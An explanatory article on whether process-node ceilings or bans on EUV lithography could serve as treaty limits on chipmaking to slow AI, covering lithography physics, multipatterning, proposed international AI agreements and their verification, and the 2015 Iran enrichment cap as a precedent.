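# Process-node ceilings and bans on EUV lithography as treaty limits on chipmaking

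## How chips are printed and what a treaty ceiling would restrict

A process-node ceiling is a proposed arms-control rule under which states would keep their fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, from using manufacturing processes more advanced than a stated level. A related rule would ban particular equipment, especially extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in commercial production. Interest in such rules comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips called AI accelerators, and the best accelerators are made with the newest processes. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that all of today's most advanced AI chips are made using EUV. A government that wanted to slow AI, or to be sure that a rival was slowing it, might therefore try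 to limit how good the chips can get.

No treaty yet sets a process-node ceiling or bans EUV lithography. The closest existing practice is export control, such as the Netherlands' block on sales of EUV machines to China. A supplier country can impose export controls without the buyer's agreement, whereas a treaty ceiling would bind a state that had signed it and had presumably let inspectors in. How much either kind of limit can achieve depends heavily on the physics of printing, because fine patterns can be printed in more than one way.

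### One layer of a chip

A chip's transistors, the switches that do the computing, are at the bottom, beneath a stack of metal wiring. The fab builds the chip layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across.

To make one layer of wires, a fab uses a deposition machine to cover the wafer with insulating oxide and another machine to coat the oxide with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The wafer then goes into the lithography machine. *Lithography principles*, published by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, describes it as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for this layer. The optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist, then the wafer shifts a little and the machine prints the next copy. After a developer washes away the exposed resist, an etching machine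 cuts trenches into the uncovered oxide. Deposition fills the trenches with copper, and a polisher removes the excess, leaving the wires. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, and each new pattern must align with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay.

Pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, measured from the same edge of each. Chipmakers particularly track the gate pitch, which sets how close together transistors can be, and the minimum metal pitch, which sets how close together the finest wires can be.

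### Node names and what they measure

Chipmakers sell their processes under names such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". Each name refers to a process node, a generation of technology, and once also gave the length of a physical feature. The smallest feature on a 130 nm chip was 130 nm across, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). Engineers later found other ways to pack circuits more densely, such as building transistors upwards, but marketing departments kept lowering the number. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* points out that by the 7 nm generation, the transistor gate, which the name had once described, was about 15 nm long.

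Process names are not comparable between companies either. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, treat Intel's 10 nm process as roughly equal to the 7 nm processes of Taiwan's TSMC and Korea's Samsung. A treaty that banned everything "below 10 nm" without defining the term would permit Intel's process and forbid the roughly equivalent ones at TSMC and Samsung.

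Pitches are a better basis because a laboratory can cut open a finished chip and measure them. The figures below are all for processes from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, so they form one series. The 28 nm values are from a teardown reported by Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* gives the 16 nm and 7 nm values, and Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives the 5 nm values. The 3 nm row combines a gate pitch from one variant of the process with a metal pitch from another, both reported by Jones (2023) in *IEDM 2022*. The last column is the product of the two pitches, which is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy, according to an engineer at the chip designer Arm cited in *The Node Is Nonsense*.

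| Node class | Gate pitch (nm) | Minimum metal pitch (nm) | Gate × metal (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about 118 | about 96 | about 11,300 |
| 16/14 nm | 90 | 64 | 5,760 |
| 7 nm | 57 | 40 | 2,280 |
| 5 nm | 51 | 28 | about 1,430 |
| 3 nm | 45 | 23 | about 1,040 |

Judging by the pitches, the area at 3 nm is about 11 times smaller than at 28 nm, whereas the node names taken literally would imply some 87 times. The step from 28 to 16/14 nm roughly halves the area, the step from there to 7 nm divides it by about 2.5, and going from 7 nm to 3 nm divides it by a little more than two. A ceiling therefore takes away much less density than the names suggest, though new nodes also improve speed or power use. According to WikiChip Fuse, TSMC's 7 nm process is 35–40% faster than its 16 nm process, or uses 65% less power.

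Pitch also has a weakness as a legal measure, because a less advanced process can have a smaller pitch than a more advanced one. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured a metal pitch of 32.5 nm on a 7 nm-class process that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC runs without EUV, and 36 nm on Intel's far more advanced 18A. Intel could space the wires on the front of the chip farther apart because it had moved the power wiring to the back. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's roadmap body, has proposed a label with three numbers: gate pitch, metal pitch and the number of tiers of transistors stacked on the chip. A treaty would probably need a similar measure.

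### Why a single DUV exposure stops near 80 nm

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, which is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, such as the resist and the shape of the illumination. Engineers can lower k₁, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

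Most modern fabs rely mainly on immersion DUV, which uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35; without the water it cannot exceed 1, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. Dividing 193 by 1.35 gives 143 nm. A quarter of that, 35.7 nm, is the theoretical minimum half-pitch, so the minimum pitch is about 71 nm.

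No fab reaches the theoretical minimum pitch of 71 nm with a single exposure, though there is little room left for improvement. ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), the industry's joint roadmap, put the limit of single optical exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm, which is a pitch of 80 nm and a k₁ of 0.28. The design rules of TSMC's later 7 nm process allow single exposure down to a pitch of 76 nm.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Nearly all materials absorb it, so the optics must be mirrors in a vacuum, which limits the standard EUV machine to a numerical aperture of 0.33. The shorter wavelength more than makes up for the low aperture. The same calculation gives 13.5 / 0.33 = 40.9 nm and a floor of 10.2 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm. ASML's newest model, High-NA, raises the aperture to 0.55 and lowers the minimum pitch to about 12 nm.

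In practice EUV also falls short of its theoretical resolution limit, partly because of random defects. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons, and random variation in where they land can break a wire or join two together. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), the successor to the older roadmap, predicts that these defects will get worse as features shrink. It also concludes that EUV will not replace multipatterning and that fabs will probably expose some layers twice with EUV as well.

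### How multipatterning gets below the limit

The Rayleigh criterion limits how close together two lines can be in one exposure, but a fab can print every second line first and the rest later. All multipatterning, which builds one layer's pattern in several steps, works because the limit applies only within a single exposure.

The simplest version is double exposure, or litho-etch-litho-etch. If a design calls for wires at a pitch of 64 nm, as in the 16/14 nm class, software splits them between two masks so that each mask carries every other wire at a pitch of 128 nm, which is easier to print. The fab exposes the first mask and etches its pattern into the wafer, then applies fresh resist, exposes the second mask with a shift of 64 nm, and etches again.

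The machine uses alignment marks on the wafer to position the second mask, with an error that SemiWiki, a trade site, puts at roughly 10 nm for processes of that period. If the wires and gaps should each be 32 nm wide, a 10 nm error makes the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 42 nm. Designers have to leave room for that error, so two exposures do not double the density. A third mask tightens the tolerance to 3 or 4 nm.

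Self-aligned double patterning removes this error by letting chemistry do the splitting. It goes as follows:

1. The fab prints a set of temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch that one exposure can manage, say 80 nm.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over everything, the sides of the ridges included.
3. It etches the film straight down. The film disappears from the flat surfaces and survives only as thin walls, called spacers, on both sides of each ridge.
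4. It dissolves the ridges. Two spacers now stand where there was one mandrel, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. It uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below, and a further mask blocks off the places where the design calls for no line.

No exposure in this sequence has to place one set of fine lines between the lines of another, which Abercrombie (2015), in *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One*, calls the method's main advantage over double exposure. The spacing depends instead on how evenly the fab deposits and etches the film. Abercrombie singles out control of that etch as the hardest part of the process. Spacers etched too far come out thin, and neighbouring wires then differ in width. The method also complicates the design. Spacers naturally form long parallel lines, but a real circuit needs lines that end, so the fab has to cut them using additional masks. SemiWiki's analysis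 of metal wiring at a pitch of 38 nm, which it places at the limit of DUV double patterning, describes one exposure for the mandrels and two more for the cuts.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning runs the spacer trick twice, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for the second. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes how engineers used it to make fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form modern transistors. They printed lines at a 90 nm pitch with immersion DUV and transferred them into a mandrel. They deposited silicon dioxide spacers one layer of atoms at a time, etched them with a fluorine plasma and removed the mandrel with an oxygen plasma. After cleaning in dilute acid, they deposited and etched a second set of spacers, removed the material underneath with a chlorine plasma, and etched the pattern into the silicon. A single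 exposure at a 90 nm pitch produced fins at a 22.5 nm pitch, each about 7 nm wide at the top.

Small errors in the two films made the spacing between fins uneven. This variation is called pitch walking, and Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* links it to losses in performance and power efficiency. Pitch walking averaged 0.5 nm in these fins. The edges of the fins were harder to control than their spacing, and still varied by about 2 nm.

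In theory, quadruple patterning reduces the minimum pitch of immersion DUV from 76 nm to 19 nm, which is finer than the metal pitch of TSMC's 3 nm process. But this applies only to parallel lines. The same technique doesn't work for the cuts or the vertical connections between layers, so the fab needs more masks to place them as the lines get closer together.

TSMC's original 7 nm process, in production from April 2018, used no EUV. WikiChip Fuse lists quadruple patterning for its fins, double patterning for its gates and five lowest metal layers, and single exposure for the eight metal layers above. If each of those five layers takes three exposures, as in the scheme SemiWiki describes, they need fifteen passes through the lithography machines instead of five, with extra rounds of deposition, etching and cleaning in between, so a fab with a fixed number of machines produces fewer wafers.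 Each extra pass can also spoil some dies (the individual chips on a wafer), and these losses accumulate. If every extra pass spoiled one die in two hundred, twenty extra passes would spoil about one in ten.

### Five possible ceilings

A treaty could draw its line in many places. These five run from the loosest to the tightest.

| Ceiling | Finest logic process left | Lithography machines left in use |
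|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's frontier | 2 nm class | All, including EUV |
| Ban on EUV | 7 nm class, and somewhat beyond at rising cost | Immersion DUV and older |
| Ban on 7 nm-class processes, however made | 10 nm or 16/14 nm class, depending on the definition | Immersion DUV and older; EUV only for memory, if at all |
| 16/14 nm ceiling | 16/14 nm class | Immersion DUV and older, with double patterning |
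| 28 nm ceiling | 28 nm class | Immersion DUV and older, with little or no multipatterning |

A freeze would stop only the next steps in chipmaking, without taking away any existing capability. Those steps are already getting smaller in the dimensions that a treaty would most naturally measure. The Belgian research centre imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and looks to stacked transistors for later gains. A freeze that limited only pitches would allow this stacking, which is a good reason to include Gargini's count of tiers.

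Unlike a node ceiling, a ban on EUV restricts a machine rather than the chips made with it. That makes the ban easy to check in one respect. According to VerWey, an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers, and ASML is the only company that sells it. But the ban does not correspond to any node. Before EUV entered production, SemiWiki wrote that a fab with enough process steps and money could reach 7 nm without it, and TSMC then did so. The ban would also affect memory chips as well as AI accelerators, because makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, have begun to use EUV in volume.

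A finished chip is also poor evidence that a factory has breached an EUV ban. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections but declined to attribute any layer to EUV. Inspectors enforcing such a ban would have to look at the factory floor. For a node ceiling, the chips are better evidence than the factory floor, if inspectors can obtain them.

Banning 7 nm-class processes by any method would stop chipmakers from using multipatterning to reach 7 nm, but it would also lead to disputes over definitions, which export lawyers have already had. TSMC's 10 nm process had a metal pitch of 42 nm, against 40 nm at 7 nm. Judged by the product of the gate and metal pitches, its transistors took up only about a fifth more area. A treaty that banned 7 nm but allowed 10 nm would therefore lose most of its intended benefit. The next natural place for the limit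 is between 10 nm and 16/14 nm, where the metal pitch jumps to 64 nm.

The 28 nm ceiling coincides with a real change in how chips are printed. SemiWiki calls 28 nm the last node that does not require double patterning. *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James, 2023) records that TSMC had to adopt double patterning for the critical layers of the next node, 20 nm, because its 64 nm metal pitch was too fine for a single exposure. A treaty that banned both EUV and multipatterning would therefore limit chips to roughly 28 nm without naming a node. The drafters would still need to word the ban carefully, because a blanket rule of one exposure per layer could also outlaw some 28 nm chips. The 28 nm chip in the Semiconductor Digest teardown seemed to have had its gates printed with one mask and trimmed with another.

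Processes of 28 nm and older are called mature nodes. Wong and Plummer list car electronics, display drivers and power controllers among the products made with them, so this ceiling would still allow a large and useful industry.

A 28 nm ceiling would also leave the lithography machines in place. Chips at this node have a metal pitch of 96 nm, and a dry DUV machine cannot print a pitch below 96.5 nm in one exposure, even with a numerical aperture of exactly 1 and a k₁ of exactly 0.25. In practice, a 28 nm fab therefore needs immersion DUV, which TSMC also used for 7 nm. Every ceiling in the table from the EUV ban downwards thus permits the same basic type of lithography machine. A 28 nm fab still lacks the extra deposition and etching equipment, the tighter alignment, and engineers who have made the longer process sequence work. These obstacles would delay a state that had decided to break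 out of the treaty, but the length of the delay is much harder to estimate than the optical limits.

### Quality and quantity

All five ceilings limit the quality of chipmaking, meaning how much computing a fab can get out of each wafer. They do not limit how many wafers a state processes. A quantity limit would cap the number of wafers or accelerators, or the total compute (arithmetic capacity), that a state may own. The compute a state can add in a year is roughly the number of wafers times the working dies per wafer times the compute per die. A node ceiling affects the last two factors but does not limit the number of wafers.

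The two kinds of limit interact in practice because multipatterning takes extra machine time. If a state under an EUV ban used its immersion machines to print finer pitches, it would produce fewer wafers unless it could buy more machines.

A 28 nm ceiling would instead tempt a state to compensate by producing more wafers. Based on the product of the pitches, a transistor at 28 nm takes up about five times the area of one at 7 nm, so a state would need about five times as many wafers to make the same number of transistors. That is expensive, but a large country could consider building more fabs to close the gap. The older transistors would still be slower and use more power, however many wafers the state produced.

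## Proposals to restrict chipmaking by international agreement

No published draft agreement appears to set a process-node ceiling or ban EUV lithography outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. The hardware restrictions it lists are export controls, caps on chip production and limits on outsiders' access to cloud computing, and it lists no limit on how advanced a fab's process may be. Only two of the eight proposals include controls on fab equipment. An op-ed has reportedly called for a treaty to halt nodes beyond about 2 nm, but that is not a drafted rule.

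However, people have proposed monitoring fabs, stopping them from making AI chips, restricting research into better processes, and closing fabs altogether. Some of these measures would work much like a process-node ceiling.

### Early ideas

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly around 2012, the writer Gwern argued that global regulation of fabs could delay whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, and therefore many more years of Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper processors. Gwern claimed to have shown only that governments could cause this delay, not that its benefits would outweigh its harms.

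Gwern considered both stopping research and eliminating fabs. If research stopped, fabs could still make their existing processes somewhat more efficient, but the gains would soon level off. Without fabs, new knowledge from research would be useless because nobody could make chips in volume. A freeze at today's frontier resembles the first option. Gwern thought fabs were an unusually good place to intervene because fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and because small disturbances could be very damaging. In 2010, a power dip of less than a tenth of a second at a Toshiba memory plant cut its output for the quarter by 20%.

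Gwern also concluded from nuclear proliferation that governments can suppress cutting-edge technology much more easily than simple designs from decades ago. This suggests that a process-node ceiling near the frontier would be easier to enforce than one at 28 nm, though it would remove less computing power.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias brought the idea to a wider audience in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022). He worried that strict American rules would hand the lead to less careful Chinese companies, and that no regulator could reach every AI researcher in the world. He saw ASML as a possible way around both problems, because fabs needed its EUV machines to make modern chips, and those machines had taken 17 years and $9 billion to develop. Fabs depend on EUV less than this suggests, since TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use it.

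A forum post, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* (2023), proposes that governments ban or severely regulate faster SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") chips, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, as AI accelerators do. The post calls these chips the enriched uranium of AI. Physics research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget. Making the fissile material was the expensive part, so non-proliferation efforts concentrate there. The cap on uranium enrichment in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal follows the same logic. A SIMD ban would restrict chip design but not the manufacturing process, so a fab could still move to 2 nm and beyond as long as it made ordinary processors.

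### What the most detailed draft would do to fabs

The fullest treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's drafters say there that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

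The agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would form its first Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. Its central limits are on how people use chips. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit.

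Article II of the draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28 nm process or better, but no article forbids fabs from making them. The definition matters mainly for trade, because members would need authorization to sell advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. It also leaves a small gap, since the draft treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, and an accelerator made at 40 nm would arguably escape the rules on AI chips.

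Under Article VI, which covers production, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly until it was installed in a declared data centre. They would also monitor production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data. Wherever the technical body could not track the output, production of AI chips would stop until it could. Permission to operate would therefore depend on monitoring rather than process node, so a well-monitored 3 nm fab could keep making accelerators even if an unmonitored 14 nm fab had to stop.

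Scher and colleagues think such monitoring is practical because the industry is concentrated. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which they believe only two or three plants can run. Phone chips come from some of the same lines, but inspectors could recognize AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. They cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, and weigh and sometimes x-ray the vehicles that came out. They admit that a chip's function is harder to judge from the outside than a missile's. TSMC's location in Taiwan also raises a diplomatic problem. They suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits international nuclear inspectors through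 an agreement with the United States.

The draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips, because a fab can produce chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. Members could normally expect approval to sell AI chips to one another. Selling equipment for making them would require the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues especially fear that a country might join, build up an AI chip supply chain under the agreement's protection, and then withdraw.

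This equipment rule might restrict chipmaking more than anything else in the draft. It applies to transfers within countries as well as between them, and the Council acts only when the United States and China both agree. China could therefore veto the sale of an ASML machine to TSMC, and the United States could veto a Chinese toolmaker's sale to a Chinese fab. Under export controls, only the supplier countries have that power. If either government used its veto routinely, fabs would struggle to expand or move to a new node.

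A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice. In that time it would have to send its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody that the Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. No earlier treaty that Scher and colleagues found goes this far. The rule is weakest for the United States and China, the members for which it matters most, because either would apparently keep its veto on the Council during its notice period. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, and moving key equipment to third countries that could confiscate it.

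The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member builds up enough capacity for a quick breakout. If monitoring and smuggling prevention proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they had closed or made only other kinds of chips.

### Would the research limits freeze the frontier?

Article VIII comes closest to a node ceiling. It restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and on the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose this because monitoring depends on advanced chipmaking being complex and concentrated, and a new method might let someone make chips that nobody tracks. They add that more efficient chips would draw less power, which would make a secret data centre easier to conceal.

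If the technical body enforced this strictly, chipmaking would probably stay near the present frontier, the loosest of the five ceilings described earlier. But the article restricts research, and the draft does not forbid a fab from running a better process once it has one. A company that had finished developing its next node before the agreement took effect could arguably bring it into production.

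Some of the research could continue. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Work on a new node could fall into either category. In an emergency, the technical body's head could move the boundary immediately, but the change would need the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

The wording has also become looser. The earlier *Article VIII* on If Anyone Builds It counts any advance in making AI-relevant chips as restricted research. The later text covers only research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. A chipmaker could claim that its next node was for phones and fell outside this definition, even though the same process would make better AI accelerators.

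It is also unclear what counts as an advance. Fab engineers constantly adjust the process to raise its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Raising the yield from 40% to 80% would double the number of usable chips from each wafer without changing the node. A ban on such improvements would be hard to enforce, but allowing them would leave a large source of growth in chip output.

The biggest ambiguity is whether "advancement" means progress beyond the best process in the world or beyond the best process in a given country. On the first reading, Chinese fabs could keep working towards the processes TSMC already uses. On the second, they would have to stop where they are, and the agreement would freeze the two countries at different levels. A numerical ceiling on pitch would avoid this problem because it would apply to everyone.

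Inspectors would also have to check limits on research differently from a node ceiling. They can cut open a chip and measure its pitch, but research leaves less to measure, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside selected organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers, and suggest that monitoring the companies may be cheaper than monitoring the individuals.

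### Halting production and dismantling fabs

A few months before the MIRI draft, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outlined a blunter plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Their Chip Production Moratorium would pause the production of new AI compute worldwide. They reasoned that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, since forecasts had AI compute growing tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They also reasoned that dozens of highly advanced fabs made nearly all AI compute. Rival states could easily check compliance, because they would only have to confirm that nobody was producing new cutting-edge chips. The paper adds that a state might even impose the moratorium unilaterally as a last resort.

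If older fabs stayed open, this moratorium would act as a node ceiling for AI chips, but Barnett and colleagues do not say where "cutting-edge" begins. They consider the technology ready for confirming that a fab has shut down, using satellite images and electricity monitoring, but say that inspecting a working fab still needs significant effort. A ceiling would depend on such inspections because fabs would keep running at older nodes.

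Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes a full halt to making and selling new AI accelerators for the data centres that train models. Export controls on EUV machines and agreements with fabs would enforce the halt. The proposal is partly a supplier's embargo, since the countries that control the equipment could begin before China agreed. Knaan Harpaz hopes that having a moratorium in force would give those countries leverage in negotiations. However, export controls would not disable EUV machines already in fabs, and immersion DUV with multipatterning can still make 7 nm-class accelerators.

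Some advocates would go beyond halting production and scrap existing AI chips and advanced fabs, reversing roughly a decade of progress in AI hardware. Governments would buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unregistered chips. The advocates describe the rollback in years, not nodes, but because TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, going back a decade from 2026 implies a ceiling around 16/14 nm or 10 nm. They argue that consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved only modestly in that time. They concede that going further back gets harder and that any such effort would miss some chips.

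| Proposal | Effect on existing fabs | Effect on better processes |
|---|---|---|
| SIMD ban | No faster parallel processors; other chips continue | None |
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips only under monitoring, possibly with an annual cap | Monitoring or prohibition of research; Council veto over equipment |
| Barnett and colleagues | No new cutting-edge AI chips | No separate rule |
| Knaan Harpaz | No new accelerators for training data centres | Export controls on EUV machines |
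| Dismantling the supply chain | Closure of advanced fabs | Return to the technology of about ten years ago |

### Existing chips and better algorithms

Limits on fabs would not cover chips they have already made. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work on AI risk at the Existential Risk Observatory, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At the per-chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a cluster of 16 H100s, a cluster of 10,000 would pass their training limit in a little over a day.

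Knaan Harpaz replies that a halt would still cap the size of training runs, and would hurt developers of open models, who need to buy chips, more than the leading labs, which already own large clusters. On this view, small-scale cheating would not matter because frontier training needs more than 50,000 chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so a cluster large enough for frontier training might escape notice.

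Scher and colleagues propose a register and inspections as well as controls on production because chips already exist. They also consider the objection that letting any chips exist makes breakout too quick. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned its chips and the supply chain behind them. They chose the milder plan because they think monitoring can work and want people to keep the benefits of current AI. A node ceiling would fall between these options, since it would keep fabs and chips but make replacement chips worse than they would otherwise be. It would also take effect slowly, because owners now retire accelerators after a few years partly because better ones come out, and under a ceiling they would probably keep the old ones longer.

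Better algorithms are a more serious threat to any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Judging by pitch, chips made at a 28 nm ceiling would have about a fifth of the transistor density of 7 nm chips and about an eleventh of that of 3 nm chips. Algorithmic progress at the estimated rate would make up the first gap in about eighteen months and the second in a little over two years. Density is only a rough guide to performance, but the comparison explains why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. They admit that such a restriction is controversial and normally a bad idea.

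Barnett and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that restricting algorithmic research would help their production moratorium but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. That is hard to reconcile with the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress, which would compound to a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Progress might slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, but it would have to slow a great deal for their claim to hold.

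Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. As the compute needed for a violation falls, a smaller and simpler fab would be enough, and eventually someone could build one covertly. They do not consider this pressing, because even then the fab would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so the search for hidden data centres would fail first. They suggest strengthening fab controls by tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

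Their argument also applies to a node ceiling. If dangerous training needs fewer operations every year, older chips become good enough for it, and a ceiling that was low enough when states signed the treaty would have to come down later. Each reduction would close fabs that the treaty had allowed.

Knaan Harpaz also addresses the worry about a hardware overhang, in which algorithms improve during a halt and then produce a sudden jump when new chips return, and answers that governments could lift a moratorium in small steps. That would help only if governments kept control of the chip supply, and a state that broke out of the treaty would not follow the schedule.

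### Unequal burdens and countries that refuse

A freeze affects countries differently depending on their starting point. Knaan Harpaz puts China two to three generations behind in AI chips and argues that a deal should therefore appeal to Beijing, because a country that is losing a race gains from freezing the gap while it is manageable. Gwern had expected China to refuse. The Chinese government's main mandate is economic growth, it tends to see international agreements as tools of a system biased against it, and it claims the right to develop as the West did. A freeze that left TSMC several nodes ahead of every Chinese fab would confirm that suspicion. A common ceiling low enough to bind both sides would be fairer in this respect, but it would take much more away from Taiwan and the United States.

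Limits on chipmaking would also harm people who have no part in the AI race. Gwern warned that a limit on fabs would probably act as a price floor on computing and hurt buyers in poor countries. Knaan Harpaz accepts that a moratorium would disrupt weather modelling and medical imaging along with AI, and would probably cause a recession. The counterargument is that existing chips would continue to serve current work, and that stopping becomes more expensive every year as the economy comes to depend more on AI investment.

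Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign their agreement. They expect that to change if leaders come to believe there is even a 10% chance of human extinction, and they propose a six-stage sequence of steps that could begin earlier. Negotiations would cover the monitoring of chip production only from the third stage, after voluntary disclosures and exchanges of information about data centres.

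Other countries would have an incentive to join, because members could make and own AI chips under supervision while outsiders could expect to be refused both chips and chipmaking equipment. The draft permits sanctions against a country that carried on regardless, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Gwern predicted with near certainty that no state would ever bomb a fab to delay AI. The United States had a clearer case for attacking the Soviet nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but chose not to. Scher and colleagues address such doubts by writing the threat into the treaty, on the theory that explicit terms deter better than vague ones.

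Supplier countries could also act without a treaty. In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that only organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's most advanced machines. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned American chip venture. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, rejected the plan, arguing that only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI.

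## The enrichment cap in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for a process-node ceiling is the enrichment cap in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015). Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could keep running an enrichment plant as long as its product stayed within that limit. Under its terms, the deal sets no precedent for any other state, but treaty drafters can still borrow the design.

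Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Power reactors typically need 3–5% uranium-235 and weapons about 90%. To enrich uranium, a plant turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so engineers connect many in cascades.

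### What Iran agreed to

The cap was one of several limits, and they did not all last equally long.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67% | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the first-generation IR-1 type, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
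| Research using uranium | Four advanced centrifuge types, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Other enrichment methods, such as lasers | None | 10 years |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Inventory and surveillance | 20 years |

Together, the limits were meant to meet a target for breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, issued in April 2015 after negotiators agreed on the outline, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran would still be able to build a bomb, but other governments would have time to notice and respond.

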